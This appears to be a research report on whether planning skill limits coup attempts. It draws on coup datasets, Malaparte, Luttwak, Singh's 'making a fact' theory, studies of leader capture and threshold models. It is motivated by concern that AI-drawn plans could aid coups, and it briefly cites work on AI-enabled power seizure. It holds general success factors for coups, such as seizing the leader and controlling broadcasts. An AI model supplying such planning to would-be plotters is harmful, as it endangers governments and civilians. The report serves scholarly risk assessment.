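# Whether planning expertise is a binding constraint on coup attempts

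## What would it mean for planning skill to hold coups back?

A coup d'état is an illegal seizure of executive power by people who already belong to the state, most often army officers. There have been hundreds of attempts since 1950, and about half brought down the government. Scholars disagree about why coups succeed. Some credit careful operational planning, while others, most notably the political scientist Naunihal Singh, hold that a coup succeeds once officers come to believe that it has already worked. The dispute matters more in practice now that AI systems can easily draw up plans. If would-be coup makers mostly lack a good plan, these systems could make coups more frequent or more successful, but a better plan would change little if they mostly lack something else.

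### What counts as a coup

The political scientists Powell and Thyne, in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt move by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. They exclude legal pressure, such as when a Thai general urged his prime minister to step down in 2008. They also exclude action by rebels, crowds or foreign armies, because these groups are outside the state, so the Tanzanian army's removal of Idi Amin from Uganda in 1979 was an invasion. They do count the 1953 overthrow of Iran's prime minister Mosaddeq, which probably depended on the CIA, because Iranians carried it out. An attempt need not involve bloodshed, and most do not.

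A plot is a conspiracy to stage a coup, whether or not it leads to an attempt. In October 2000, Haiti's government arrested eight senior police officers for allegedly conspiring against it. The alleged conspiracy was at most a plot, because no one had yet tried to seize power.

A self-coup (*autogolpe* in Spanish) is a move by a leader already in office to take or keep power illegally. The word "coup" once had a meaning closer to this. Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues (2022), in *Forum*, find the earliest serious treatment in the work of Gabriel Naudé, a French scholar who in 1639 applied the term to the extraordinary acts of princes. Modern researchers separate self-coups from coups. Marshall and Marshall (2016), in *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015 Codebook*, flag self-coups in a separate column and do not count them as coups. It also makes sense to separate them in a study of planning skill,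 because a president who overrides the constitution usually has ministries and military staffs to do the planning.

Success is harder to define. Powell and Thyne require the perpetrators to seize power and hold it for at least seven days, so the Soviet hardliners who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 failed. Singh also uses a week, and adds that the new government must differ in substance from the old one, according to the definition quoted in Anderson's *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (2016). Marshall and Marshall require a month. Powell and Thyne admit that one week is somewhat arbitrary, but they prefer it to judging whether the conspirators got the government they wanted, because outsiders can seldom know what that was. All of these definitions cover the seizure of power and little of what follows, which suits this report because the seizure is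 the part that an operational plan covers.

### How often coups happen, and how often they work

Powell and Thyne built their list by merging fourteen earlier datasets and checking the entries against news archives. They threw out some 800 entries, including 171 for which they found no evidence, 167 that involved no open challenge to the executive (mostly plots and rumours), and 52 self-coups. That left 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227, or 49.7 per cent, succeeded. Singh, in *Seizing Power* (2014), counted 471 attempts over a shorter period, from 1950 to 2000. His definition is narrower in one respect, since it requires some part of the army, police or security forces to take part, so his higher count probably reflects differences in sources and in judgments about unclear cases.

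By the end of 2023 the Powell and Thyne list had grown to 491 attempts, 245 of them successful, which is still almost exactly half. The attempts were spread over more than 12,000 country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year), or about four attempts per hundred country-years. They were heavily clustered in certain countries. Bolivia had 23 attempts between 1950 and 1984, while Mexico had none. Anderson reports Singh's finding that 80 per cent of the countries of sub-Saharan Africa had at least one attempt between 1950 and 2000, compared with 50 per cent in Asia.

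Success rates vary much less between regions than the number of attempts does. Powell and Thyne recorded 169 attempts in Africa and 59 in Asia, but between 46 and 56 per cent succeeded in every region except Europe, which had only 12 attempts. The rate has varied more over time, with 12 of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010 succeeding. Whatever makes coup attempts more common in some regions does not seem to make them much more likely to succeed.

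Recent attempts include both successes and failures. The military ousted Madagascar's president, Andry Rajoelina, in October 2025 after weeks of protests, according to the Kenyan newspaper The Standard. The fact-checking site Dubawa lists a successful coup in Guinea-Bissau on 26 November 2025 and a failed one in Benin on 7 December. The Benin attempt collapsed after regional forces and the Nigerian Air Force intervened, according to the military magazine ADF. On 29 August 2026, soldiers in Niger's capital, Niamey, fought forces loyal to the ruling junta for several hours before the defence ministry announced that it had regained control. allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) describes this as the junta's most serious challenge since it took power in 2023. Powell provisionally added the attempt to the dataset the day it happened and announced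 substantial revisions to the whole dataset. The totals above may therefore change, although the overall success rate has stayed near one half through every update so far.

### The plan and the knowledge behind it

Planning expertise is the skill of turning an aim and the available forces into a workable sequence of actions, as a military staff does. People easily confuse it with general knowledge of how coups work, which applies to many countries. Anyone can learn from public histories that presidential guards often fight for the president, or that soldiers outside the conspiracy can decide the result. Senegal's prime minister Mamadou Dia, for example, failed in 1962 because he could not win support across the army.

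A usable plan has to fit one country and one set of forces, so it depends on facts that no general account contains. *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (Ehigiator, 2026), a report on the Niger attempt, cites a security source who said that the presidential guard drove the mutineers back from the palace, and a diplomatic source who said that the guard retook an air base with Russian help. The plotters could have known from general knowledge that the guard was a danger, but not whether it would fight that morning or whether the Russians would join it. Finding that out is intelligence work, and without it even a brilliant planner would be guessing. A coup that failed because its leaders misjudged another unit's loyalty therefore does not show that they planned badly.

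### What makes a constraint binding

Planning expertise is the binding constraint on coup attempts if it is scarce and increasing it would change the outcome more than increasing any other input, with the rest held fixed. This is a stronger claim than the undisputed one that a good plan helps.

Consider a workshop that assembles bicycles. Each bicycle needs one frame and two wheels, and no number of frames will do the work of a wheel. Output is then

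bicycles = min(frames, wheels ÷ 2).

With 10 frames and 12 wheels, the workshop can make 6 bicycles. Ten more frames would not raise that number, but two more wheels would raise it to 7. Wheels are therefore the binding constraint, even though frames are just as necessary. Once the workshop has 20 wheels, frames become the limit. If it had started with 6 frames and 12 wheels, adding only frames or only wheels would not have allowed it to make more bicycles.

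Plotters, too, need several things at once, including soldiers who will follow them, secrecy, and other officers who will stand aside. These inputs can replace one another to some degree, since a large force may succeed with a crude plan. Planning expertise can therefore be a binding constraint without being indispensable, but it must be scarce relative to the other inputs. Santos and Hani (2021) make this point about relative scarcity for skills in a national economy in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*.

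Average schooling in the developing world rose from two years in 1950 to seven in 2010, yet the income gap with rich countries widened. One possible reason is that other inputs were scarcer than schooling. Another is that the schooling taught too little. Santos and Hani cite a study of ten developing countries that found that in six of them, at least half of the young adults who had finished primary school could not read a few sentences unaided. Coup planning could run into either problem. Better plans might reach people who lack troops, or written advice might spread without making anyone a better planner.

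### Where planning could bind

A coup passes through stages, and a shortage of planning skill could matter at one and not at another. The number of successful coups in a period is

plots formed × share of plots launched × share of launched attempts that succeed.

Officers with a grievance may never begin to conspire because they do not know how, though contentment or fear could also stop them. Once a plot exists, its members may delay because they do not trust their plan, and every week of waiting gives an informer more time to expose them. After the launch, the plotters face the rest of the army, and the quality of their plan may or may not decide the outcome. The success rate of one half describes only this last stage. It is a poor guide to the earlier stages because plotters tend to launch only the coups that look promising.

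Evidence on the middle stage has to come from plots that never became attempts, and most researchers leave these out. The main exception is the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a global registry at the University of Illinois. Its current version runs from 1945 to early 2026 and lists 1,161 events: 472 realized coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. On these figures, about three in four known plots reached an attempt, and 54 per cent of the attempts succeeded. The Cline Center's definition is broader than Powell and Thyne's and includes some self-coups, so the two success rates are not strictly comparable.

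The three-in-four figure is almost certainly much too high. Powell and Thyne excluded plots partly because large news organizations often pass over them as too mundane. The Cline Center requires at least two sources for every event, which removes thinly reported conspiracies. A plot that its members drop may leave no record. If four conspiracies went unrecorded for each one on the list, the share of plots that reach an attempt would fall from 76 per cent to 39 per cent.

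The registry's growth shows how much the count depends on searching. Version 2.1.3 of the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which covered events to the end of 2023, listed 1,000 events, including 443 realized coups and 205 conspiracies. Two years later, the number of realized coups had increased by 7 per cent and the number of conspiracies by 37 per cent. Of the 161 events added, 113 came from combing through other scholars' material, including 66 that Powell and Thyne had discarded. The boundary between attempts and conspiracies also moves, as when the Cline Center reclassified a December 2022 episode in Brazil from an attempt to a conspiracy.

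Datasets can also overcount plots, because governments invent some. Marshall and Marshall separate thwarted plots from alleged ones for this reason, noting that authorities often use allegations to justify repressing opposition leaders. They are less confident in their coverage of either category than in their list of successful coups. Undercounting is still probably the larger problem, and it affects some kinds of plots more than others. An informer's betrayal leads to arrests and news coverage, but a plot that dissolves because nobody in it could produce a workable plan goes unreported. The cases that would best show that planning skill limits coup attempts are therefore the least likely to appear in any dataset.

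### Four tests

Economists face a similar difficulty in finding out what holds back a poor country's growth, and they have developed indirect ways to do it. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco proposed the approach, called growth diagnostics, as an alternative to long lists of reforms. Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner turned it into a working method in *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (2008). Santos and Hani describe how its four tests apply to skills, and each test has a counterpart for coup plotters.

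A binding constraint is usually in short supply and therefore expensive, according to the Growth Lab, Hausmann's research group at Harvard, so one test is whether people pay a lot to get more of it. Scarcity alone is weak evidence. Workers in Chiapas, Mexico's poorest state, have on average 2.2 fewer years of schooling than other Mexicans, but they also earn 35.8 per cent less than workers elsewhere with the same schooling, experience, gender and ethnic origin, which would be unlikely if employers were competing for rare skills. Plotters have no wage market, so the value they place on planning expertise has to be inferred from what they give up for it. If a lack of expertise were holding them back, they would go out of their way to recruit a skilled planner, accept the added risk of exposure and promise a large share of the spoils. But an experienced staff officer also brings rank and friends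 in other units, and plotters might be offering that much for those instead.

The next test is whether coup attempts or successes increase when planning skill becomes more common, through military education or the publication of handbooks. Attempts and successes need separate checks, since easier planning could lead more people to try without improving anyone's odds. Military education is also an imperfect test of the effect of skill, because an officer who attends a staff college gains better contacts and promotion prospects as well as new skills.

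Actors who face a binding constraint also try to get around it. Firms short of skilled workers train their own or hire from abroad. Plotters short of planning skill would likely copy earlier coups, seek foreign advisers, or choose schemes simple enough to need little planning. If they instead spend most of their limited time and secrecy sounding out commanders, and little working out details, this suggests that allies are scarcer than planning skill. Foreign backing is ambiguous evidence, because a sponsor may supply money and assurances along with a plan.

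The last test is called "camels and hippos", after the idea that deserts have more camels than hippos because camels need less water. Similarly, if planning expertise held coups back, the coups that occur and succeed should disproportionately be those that need little of it, such as a takeover by commanders who can give orders to most of the army. Elaborate operations by scattered junior officers should be rare and should usually fail. But top commanders also differ from junior officers in other ways, most importantly in their authority over troops, so the test would have to compare plotters of similar rank to show that planning explains the difference.

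## What do accounts that stress operational planning claim?

Singh uses the term "coups as battles" for the view that the more competent side wins. On this view, a coup attempt is a small, fast military operation, and its outcome depends on the relative strength of rebels and loyalists and on how well each side uses its forces. The historian Danny Orbach, in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), associates the view mainly with Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État*, a handbook published in 1968 and revised in 2016. The Italian journalist Curzio Malaparte argued for a more extreme version in 1931, claiming that the right technique would work in any modern country. Singh objects that the two sides in a coup want to rule the same country and seldom fight to the finish, so fighting skill affects the outcome less than it would in a war.

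### Malaparte's technical thesis

According to Bernardini's (2012) review of *Tecnica del colpo di Stato*, which Malaparte wrote in 1930, the book's thesis is that seizing or defending a modern state has become a technical problem rather than a political one. Malaparte thought that control of the state lay in control of its electricity, railways and telephones. He argued that because governments guarded palaces and ministries, as they would against a riot, a small force of armed men and engineers could seize these services first and deal with the government afterwards. He credited Trotsky with doing this in Russia in October 1917, and thought Trotsky could have done the same in Berlin or London.

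Malaparte's account implies that planning expertise is the binding constraint almost everywhere, and he came close to saying so about Europe after the First World War. In the chapter *Wolfgang Kapp*, he describes Warsaw in the summer of 1920, when Trotsky's army was close to the city, the government was weak and the public was rebellious. Nobody attempted a coup, and Malaparte concluded that the would-be revolutionaries of Poland, like those elsewhere in Europe, did not know how. This is a claim about plots that never form, the stage for which there is the least evidence. There would also have been no attempt if the revolutionaries had known what to do but had too few followers, and Malaparte offers little to separate the two explanations.

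The chapter's main case is the Kapp Putsch of March 1920. Troops under General von Lüttwitz occupied Berlin within hours and without bloodshed, and made Wolfgang Kapp, a senior official, chancellor. The elected government fled to Dresden and called a general strike. Berlin lost its trains, bread and newspapers, many civil servants refused to recognise the new government, and Kapp gave up power on 17 March. Malaparte blames the plotters for forgetting to seize the main power plants and railway stations. But his own narrative suggests that they were short of workers, since the workforce had walked out and soldiers who seized a power station would still have needed someone to run it. Kapp asked engineers and skilled workers of his own to restart the services, but too late, according to Malaparte. A better plan might have had these replacements ready sooner, but they could hardly have replaced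 a workforce on strike across Prussia.

Some of Malaparte's successful cases also count against his theory. In another chapter of the book, the Tikhanov Library's *Józef Piłsudski*, he lists Cromwell, Napoleon and Lenin among the men who knew everything about a coup except its technique. All three ended up in power. Malaparte thought Lenin owed this to Trotsky, and he implied that Napoleon's 1799 coup succeeded because of his brother Lucien. Yet Bernardini notes that Malaparte also quoted Tocqueville's verdict that no coup was ever worse conceived or conducted than Napoleon's. Even if Lucien saved it, a coup that succeeded despite its plan fits poorly with a theory in which technique decides the outcome.

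In a speech to students in Copenhagen, *In Defence Of October*, Trotsky (1932) rejected the credit Malaparte had given him and called the dialogues Malaparte had written for him and Lenin an invention from beginning to end. He asked why successful revolutions were so rare if a few technical recipes were enough. He said no recipe could have produced the October Revolution without the conditions in Russia, where peasant revolts had reached 482 of the country's 642 districts by the autumn of 1917. As a Marxist, Trotsky was bound to credit social classes over tacticians, and Malaparte could answer his argument from rarity by saying that hardly anyone had learned the recipe. October 1917 was also not a coup in Powell and Thyne's sense, since a party from outside the state led it. Still, Malaparte had only one success of the kind he described, and one success in a collapsing country cannot show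 that conditions are irrelevant.

### Luttwak's narrower claim

Luttwak, a strategist who has advised the US Department of Defense, starts instead from the separation between a modern state's politicians and its permanent professional officials and armed forces. Officials and soldiers mostly obey whoever holds the office above them, and they keep working when that person changes. Luttwak argues that plotters therefore need to win over only a small but critical part of the state and use it to cut the leaders off from the rest, which should then obey the new leaders.

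Luttwak puts so much weight on speed and secrecy because they limit how many troops can oppose the coup. Plotters almost never command more troops than the government does on paper, but most of the army is far from the capital, has no orders, or does not yet know that anything has happened. The plotters therefore need to outmatch only the units able to act against them before the outcome is settled. Secrecy keeps the number of those units small at the start, and speed settles the outcome before more can respond. Luttwak warns that even a single loyal formation could intervene and defeat the whole attempt.

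Beliefs also matter in Luttwak's account. He expected early gains to convince loyalists that the coup was unstoppable, so that they would give up without a battle. He differs from Singh mostly on what convinces them. For Luttwak, it is the plotters' actual control of the capital, which requires a good plan.

### Why such a coup would need a good planner

Coup plotters have little chance to keep reserves, watch the ground for weeks or rehearse, as an army attacking a foreign enemy can. Every extra recruit might inform on them, so they work with few people and have nobody to spare when something goes wrong. Their first open move warns the government, so the others must follow almost at once. The units involved cannot practise together without revealing what they are practising for, so mistakes that an exercise would have exposed appear during the coup attempt.

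A little arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose that eight things must all go right and that each has a 90 per cent chance, independently of the others. The chance that all eight go right is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43.

A planner who raised each chance to 95 per cent would lift the total to 66 per cent, and one who eliminated the need for two of the eight would lift it to 53 per cent. Small improvements in detail add up to a large improvement overall, which is the strongest argument for the value of a skilled staff officer.

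The steps of a real coup are seldom independent. The German officers who tried to overthrow the Nazi regime on 20 July 1944 made their plan depend on Hitler's death because, as Orbach explains, both they and their enemies believed that soldiers would not follow them while he lived. Hitler survived the bomb, and the conspiracy soon collapsed, even though its leaders kept assuring other officers that the army was behind them. Carrying out the other steps well would probably not have saved it.

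The same multiplication applies to inputs other than planning. Suppose the eight-step coup also depends on a nearby garrison staying in its barracks, and the chance of it staying there is 50 per cent. The plotters' overall chance is then about 22 per cent. Better planning that raised each of the eight steps to 95 per cent would increase the overall chance to 33 per cent, but so would an ally in the garrison who raised the chance of it staying there to 77 per cent. Whether planning is the binding constraint depends on which improvement is harder for plotters to get.

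### The conditions Luttwak attaches

Luttwak devotes a chapter to when a coup is possible before he turns to strategy, planning and execution. His three preconditions are that only a small share of the population takes part in politics, that the country is substantially independent of foreign powers, and that it has a political centre plotters can identify and seize. Here he disagrees with Malaparte, who had declared the general situation of the country irrelevant.

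Each of Luttwak's preconditions removes a source of resistance that planning could not. Where few people take part in politics, the public and lower officials are likely to accept orders from whoever gives them. Germany in 1920 fell far short of this condition, because its workers were organised and its civil servants would not serve Kapp. A foreign protector can reverse a coup, as Nigeria's air force helped to do in Benin in 2025. Where regions or ethnic groups have their own power, taking the capital may not give the plotters control of the country. The 2016 edition extends the argument to stable democracies weakened by long economic distress, which suggests that Luttwak no longer regards broad political participation as lasting protection.

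Even where all three conditions hold, someone inside the state has to be willing to take part. Luttwak's method relies on the ambitions and grievances of a few people whose posts let them bring units over to the plotters or keep them from acting. A planner can help identify such people but cannot create them. Where the officers who matter are content or afraid, Luttwak's book would be of little use to a plotter.

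### When plotters capture the leader

Luttwak gives high priority to seizing the leader. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard* (Matthews 2025) tested this part of his theory statistically, using 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017, of which 193 succeeded. Matthews used news reports, biographies and histories to work out whether the plotters ever held the leader they were trying to remove. He counted leaders who later escaped and leaders the plotters killed, but not leaders who were only surrounded by troops. He then used logistic regression, which estimates how several factors together shift the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. His controls included whether a general led the attempt, the size and funding of the army, national income, democracy and the time since the last coup.

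In an otherwise typical attempt, plotters had about an 84 per cent chance of success if they captured the leader and about 25 per cent if they did not. A captive leader cannot rally supporters or give orders, and the plotters can make him resign on television, as Mali's president did in 2020.

Matthews also examined whether presidential guards outside the army's chain of command prevent plotters from capturing the leader. He excluded attempts in which the guard had joined the plot or the leader was abroad. Plotters captured the leader in an estimated 56 per cent of attempts where there was no such guard and 28 per cent where there was one. For attempts led by generals, the estimates were 69 and 39 per cent. The estimated chance of success was 84 per cent with capture and 25 per cent without it. If a guard affects the outcome only by preventing capture, these figures imply that it lowers the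 overall chance of a successful coup from about 58 to about 42 per cent. That effect is substantial, but much smaller than the difference in success between attempts with and without capture.

The larger gap probably overstates the effect of capturing the leader. Plotters with wide support in the army can more easily reach him and are also more likely to win. The data record whether a capture happened but not how early, so they may include some that happened only because the leader's side was already collapsing. Controlling for whether a general led the attempt removes part of this problem, but it is a poor measure of how many other commanders had agreed to stand aside.

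### Rival forces and the will to resist

Counterbalancing is a government's use of rival armed forces, such as presidential guards, militias, secret police and militarised police, to check the regular army. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, combined yearly data on such forces across many countries with sixteen case studies. She found that counterbalancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed but no less frequent. Creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt the following year. In her later book, she traced that increase to new militias and intelligence services, and found no significant increase after new presidential guards or militarised police.

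De Bruin describes two ways that rival forces could defeat coups. They could make coups harder to organise, since their commanders seldom meet army officers and any approach would look suspicious. They could also fight the plotters, because a new military government might disband them. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, De Bruin found the second mechanism much more prominent in her sixteen cases, twelve of which were failed attempts. A clever planner might get round the organisational difficulties, but it is harder to win over a militia that expects to lose its pay and privileges. Plotters would have to make the militia a promise it could believe, and they are poorly placed to do so when they have just broken their oath to one government.

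The statistics call for caution because leaders who fear a coup are more likely to create rival forces. According to The Strategy Bridge, De Bruin admits that she cannot rule this out as the reason attempts follow new forces. Selection could also work in the opposite direction. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) starts from the idea that dictators must time counterbalancing well because the army may retaliate. Those who manage it may be the ones who were already secure. But De Bruin found that the army's strength was only weakly related to either counterbalancing or coup success, so that explanation looks unlikely. A reviewer for PRIO, the peace research institute in Oslo, wanted to see whether the result on coup success would hold with other measures of counterbalancing.

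When Matthews included both leader capture and the number of rival forces in his model of coup success, the number of forces had no significant effect. This need not contradict De Bruin. If guards defeat coups largely by protecting the leader, controlling for his capture would hide much of their effect, and the data on rival forces also covered fewer attempts. The result suggests that one unit in the right place protects a government better than several elsewhere.

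### Good planning, or the right units nearby?

Both studies fit the view of coups as battles, since they find that armed men and their location affect who wins, but neither measures how good the plotters' plans were. The closest measure is the control for leadership by a general, which Matthews treats as a rough proxy for the quality of a plan because generals know the regime's weak points and can bring in capable people. But generals can also order thousands of soldiers to move, and the proxy does not distinguish that authority from skill.

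Position alone can be enough to capture a leader. ADF's *Niger Coup Underscores Dangers of Presidential Guards* (2023) describes how General Abdourahamane Tchiani, who had commanded Niger's presidential guard since 2011, detained President Mohamed Bazoum in July 2023. Bazoum lived inside the guard's base, had cut the guard from 2,000 men to about 700, and reportedly meant to retire Tchiani within days. Tchiani needed a motive and his men's obedience far more than a sophisticated plan. The data on leader capture end before this coup, but they include earlier ones in which a leader's protectors turned on him, and these count towards the 84 per cent just as raids do.

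Matthews compares two attempts that come closer to separating the effect of the plan from the effect of the plotters' position. In November 1960, rebel officers in Saigon took the broadcasting stations, the army headquarters and the airport, much as a handbook would advise. President Diem's guard kept them out of the palace, two loyal divisions arrived from outside the city, and the coup failed. In August 1975, two battalions under junior officers overthrew Sheikh Mujibur Rahman in Bangladesh. He had built up a militia of 30,000 to balance the army but had no presidential guard. The attackers reached his house almost unopposed and killed him, while other rebels kept the militia shut in its bases.

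Matthews concludes that guards save leaders, and the cases support him. They also offer some evidence that planning matters. The Bangladeshi officers lacked high rank and superior numbers but won by striking before a much larger force could move, as Luttwak's theory predicts for a well-run coup. The Saigon plotters also moved fast and took most of their targets, but they failed once the guard held out and the divisions arrived. Good planning seems to have helped most where the government had left a gap in its defences.

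Plotters with enough allies may hardly need an operation. De Bruin, quoted in The Strategy Bridge, observes that those who can coordinate extensively beforehand may simply announce that they have taken power, without any visible movement of troops. This suggests that operational skill matters most to plotters who can't coordinate this way, who are also the most likely to meet resistance.

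## What do accounts that stress belief in success claim?

Plotters who take power just by announcing that they have done so succeed because the people who could stop them believe the announcement. Naunihal Singh argues that belief also determines the outcome of coups that look like military operations. In his account, most officers outside the conspiracy are not firmly on either side when a coup begins. They support whichever side they expect to win, so the plotters' main task is to convince them that the coup has already succeeded.

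### Why officers back the side they expect to win

An officer who hears that a coup has begun faces two dangers. If he backs the losers, he may lose his career, his freedom or his life. If the army splits, he may have to lead his soldiers against others in the same army, and the fighting could grow into a civil war. He can reduce both dangers by choosing the side that most other officers choose, even if he prefers the other side. Sutton (2016), in a review of *Seizing Power*, points out that this assumes a lot, because both factions have to care more about avoiding bloodshed within the army than about their own interests and political beliefs.

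Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which each person does best by doing what the others do. Singh uses a version called the battle of the sexes, as the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz explains in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. In the original story, a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments. Suppose two commanders control all the troops near a capital, and one favours the coup and the other the government. If they choose different sides, they fight, and both score 0. If they choose the same side, the one who favours that side scores 2 and the other scores 1.

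Once both commanders have chosen the same side, neither gains by switching alone, so there are two stable outcomes. The commander who favours the government will still join the coup if he thinks his colleague is more than two-thirds likely to join. The one who favours the coup will stay loyal if he thinks his colleague is less than one-third likely to join. Their politics affect how much convincing they need, but a strong enough belief about what the other will do overrides those preferences. This is why Singh thinks unpopular plotters can win and popular ones can lose.

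### Making a fact

Singh uses "making a fact" to mean creating the belief that a coup has already succeeded. The plotters claim that almost the whole military supports them and that any resistance is minor. In a 2016 radio interview, On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook*, Singh said that such claims are usually premature. But if the commanders of key units believe the claims, they support the plotters and help suppress the opposition, which makes the claims true.

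A broadcast builds belief in a coup's success better than private messages do because it creates common knowledge. Singh's argument draws heavily on the work of political scientist Michael Chwe, according to a review in Good Authority. A commander who is told by telephone that the army has changed sides cannot tell whether his colleagues got the same call. If he hears the news on national radio, he knows that they heard it too, and that they know he did. Singh was unsure in 2016 whether social media could have the same effect, because Twitter spread information quickly but privately.

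Common knowledge also helps explain how a minority can beat a majority. Tom Davidson, who studies how small groups might use AI to seize power, gives an example in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. If two-thirds of an army support the government and all of them know it, the remaining third cannot win. But if the loyal units are unsure about one another, even a tenth of the army might succeed. Each loyal commander hears nobody object and takes this as a sign that the others have accepted the coup, and they interpret his silence the same way.

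A claim of success has to be credible as well as public. Singh thinks a general who appears in person is more convincing than a newsreader, since people assume a general would not identify himself unless he expected to win. Governments can use the same method to defeat a coup. Singh credits King Juan Carlos with defeating the 1981 coup attempt in Spain by going on television in military uniform to oppose it.

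It can be hard to tell whose message mattered. Hugo Chávez's 1992 coup attempt in Venezuela had widespread support, and Singh blames its failure on a garbled message from the plotters. Boleslavsky, Shadmehr and Sonin's *Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup* instead credits President Pérez's televised address to the country. Both explanations are about belief, but the plotters also failed operationally by leaving Pérez free to speak, so Luttwak's theory would explain the defeat just as well.

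### What the Ghanaian officers told Singh

Singh's most original evidence comes from Ghana. He wrote in a 2014 article for Good Authority that he spent 300 hours talking with participants in ten coup attempts there. His book analyses seven cases from 1967 to 1981 and groups them by the plotters' rank: two from the top of the military (1975 and 1978), two from the middle (1967 and 1972) and three from the bottom (May 1979, June 1979 and 1981).

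He interviewed officers who had fought for the government as well as rebels. According to Orbach, most said that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. They said they had considered their own interests and their responsibility to their soldiers, and had backed the side more likely to win. Rabinowitz adds that officers were unwilling to sacrifice their men for a lost cause. If that reluctance is typical, it helps explain why most coups involve little bloodshed, which would be puzzling if coups were battles.

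The interviews are valuable because few researchers have asked so many participants how they decided, but the officers may have understated how political they were. An officer who joined a successful coup has good reason to say that he was protecting his men rather than seeking a share of power, and one who backed the losers has good reason to play down his convictions.

In one of the seven cases, opponents of Ghana's junta gained control of the flow of information in 1967 and created what Singh calls a "fog of coup", which discouraged senior officers from resisting. Singh treats their near-success as evidence for his theory. But the attempt collapsed when mid-level officers loyal to the junta confronted the plotters and arrested them. Rabinowitz concludes that loyalty mattered more than messaging, and she seems right about the final outcome. The case supports Singh's explanation of why the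 senior officers hesitated, but it also shows that a few officers who aren't waiting to see who wins can be enough to stop a coup.

Rabinowitz also objects to the 1975 case, in which Ghana's ruler, Acheampong, purged mid-level officers and centralised power. This was a self-coup, which does not count as a coup attempt here, so six cases from Ghana remain.

Singh supplements the interviews with statistics on coup attempts worldwide. No dataset records what officers believed, so he relies on indirect measures, mainly the plotters' rank and the outcomes of earlier coups in the same country. Past success should make officers expect success again. Little (2017) develops a similar idea formally in *Coordination, Learning, and Coups*. In this model, once a regime has survived an attempt, everyone knows it is relatively strong, and officers may not rebel however unhappy they become, because each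 expects the others to stay loyal.

Both measures, past coup outcomes and the plotters' rank, could reflect something other than belief. Rabinowitz argues that officers might blame earlier failures on incompetent leaders and judge a respected new one on his merits. A run of successful coups might also reflect a weak state. Sutton notes that senior officers may simply control more force. The statistics are consistent with Singh's theory, but they do not show that belief links these measures to success.

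### How sure an officer has to be

A short calculation shows what an officer has to believe before he joins. Suppose that joining pays him g if the coup wins and costs him l if it fails. Staying loyal costs him m if the coup wins and pays him r if it fails. If he thinks that the chance of success is p, the average value of joining is pg − (1 − p)l, and the average value of staying loyal is (1 − p)r − pm. Joining is better when

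p > (l + r) / (g + m + l + r).

With g = 2, m = 3, l = 6 and r = 1, the threshold is 7/12 (about 58 per cent). An officer who thinks the coup is only slightly more likely to succeed than to fail will therefore stay loyal. The threshold is above one half because a rebel loses twice as much as a loyalist from backing the wrong side, which outweighs the slightly larger reward for a successful rebel.

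Under the same formula, an officer who likes the plotters and would gain 5 from their victory has a threshold of 47 per cent, while one who would gain nothing has a threshold of 70 per cent. Both join if they think the coup has an 80 per cent chance of success, and neither joins if they put it at 30 per cent. Their politics affect the decision only when their estimates fall between the two thresholds. Plotters can therefore gain more from one convincing claim of victory than from a long defence of their cause, at least with officers whose preferences are this moderate.

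The formula leaves out the option of staying in barracks, which exposes an officer to less punishment from either side. Waiting usually helps the plotters, who mostly need the army not to resist and seldom need all of it to fight for them. The decision to wait still depends on who the officer expects to win.

### How one commander can stop a coup

Officers judge a coup's chances partly by who has already joined it. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, analysed decisions of this kind, using a riot as his main example. He defined a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before that person does, the point where the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks. If an officer needs at least a 7/12 chance of success to join a coup, and estimates that chance by the share of ten commanders already in revolt, he will wait until six of them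 have revolted.

Suppose ten commanders have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The commander with threshold 0 rebels alone. That is enough for the one with threshold 1 to join, the two of them are enough for the one with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have joined. If the second commander's threshold is 2 instead of 1, the first commander still rebels, but nobody follows him because everyone else is waiting for at least two rebels. The number of rebels falls from ten to one, although the average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6.

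Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, state that everyone in a group of N people will join only if, for every L from 0 to N − 1, more than L people have thresholds of L or less. In the altered group, only one commander has a threshold of 1 or less, so the condition fails at L = 1 and the revolt stops after that commander joins.

Granovetter warned that it is risky to infer what people want from what a group does. After the second coup attempt, observers would probably conclude that the army was loyal and the lone rebel reckless, even though the army was almost identical to the one in which everyone rebelled. Both failed and successful coups may therefore reveal less about an army's loyalty than they seem to.

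The example also shows how making a fact could work. Suppose the lone rebel convinces everyone that a second commander has joined him, when none has. The two commanders with thresholds of 2 then join, which makes three real rebels. The commander with a threshold of 3 follows, and eventually all ten have rebelled because of a report that overstated the number of rebels by one. This is easier in the model than in a real coup, where a commander would check the report and the officer named in it might deny it.

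Real people are also less exact than these commanders. Macy and Evtushenko replaced Granovetter's sharp thresholds with probabilities, so that a person whose threshold had nearly been reached might act anyway. Under one of their settings, each of the two commanders waiting for a second rebel would have about a 12 per cent chance of moving early in each round. They found that this small amount of randomness made collective behaviour much less sensitive to gaps in the sequence, especially in larger groups. A coup depends on a few commanders and is often over in hours, so there is less opportunity for a random early move to save it. Commanders also differ in importance, which Capozza's *When Coups Win* accounts for by weighting people by their arms, command and proximity.

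### How real strength limits belief

Granovetter's commanders act in turn and can see who has moved. If they all chose at once, the coordination game would again have two stable outcomes, with either everyone or nobody joining, and the theory would not predict which one occurs. Critics could then object that Singh explains any result by saying that officers must have expected it.

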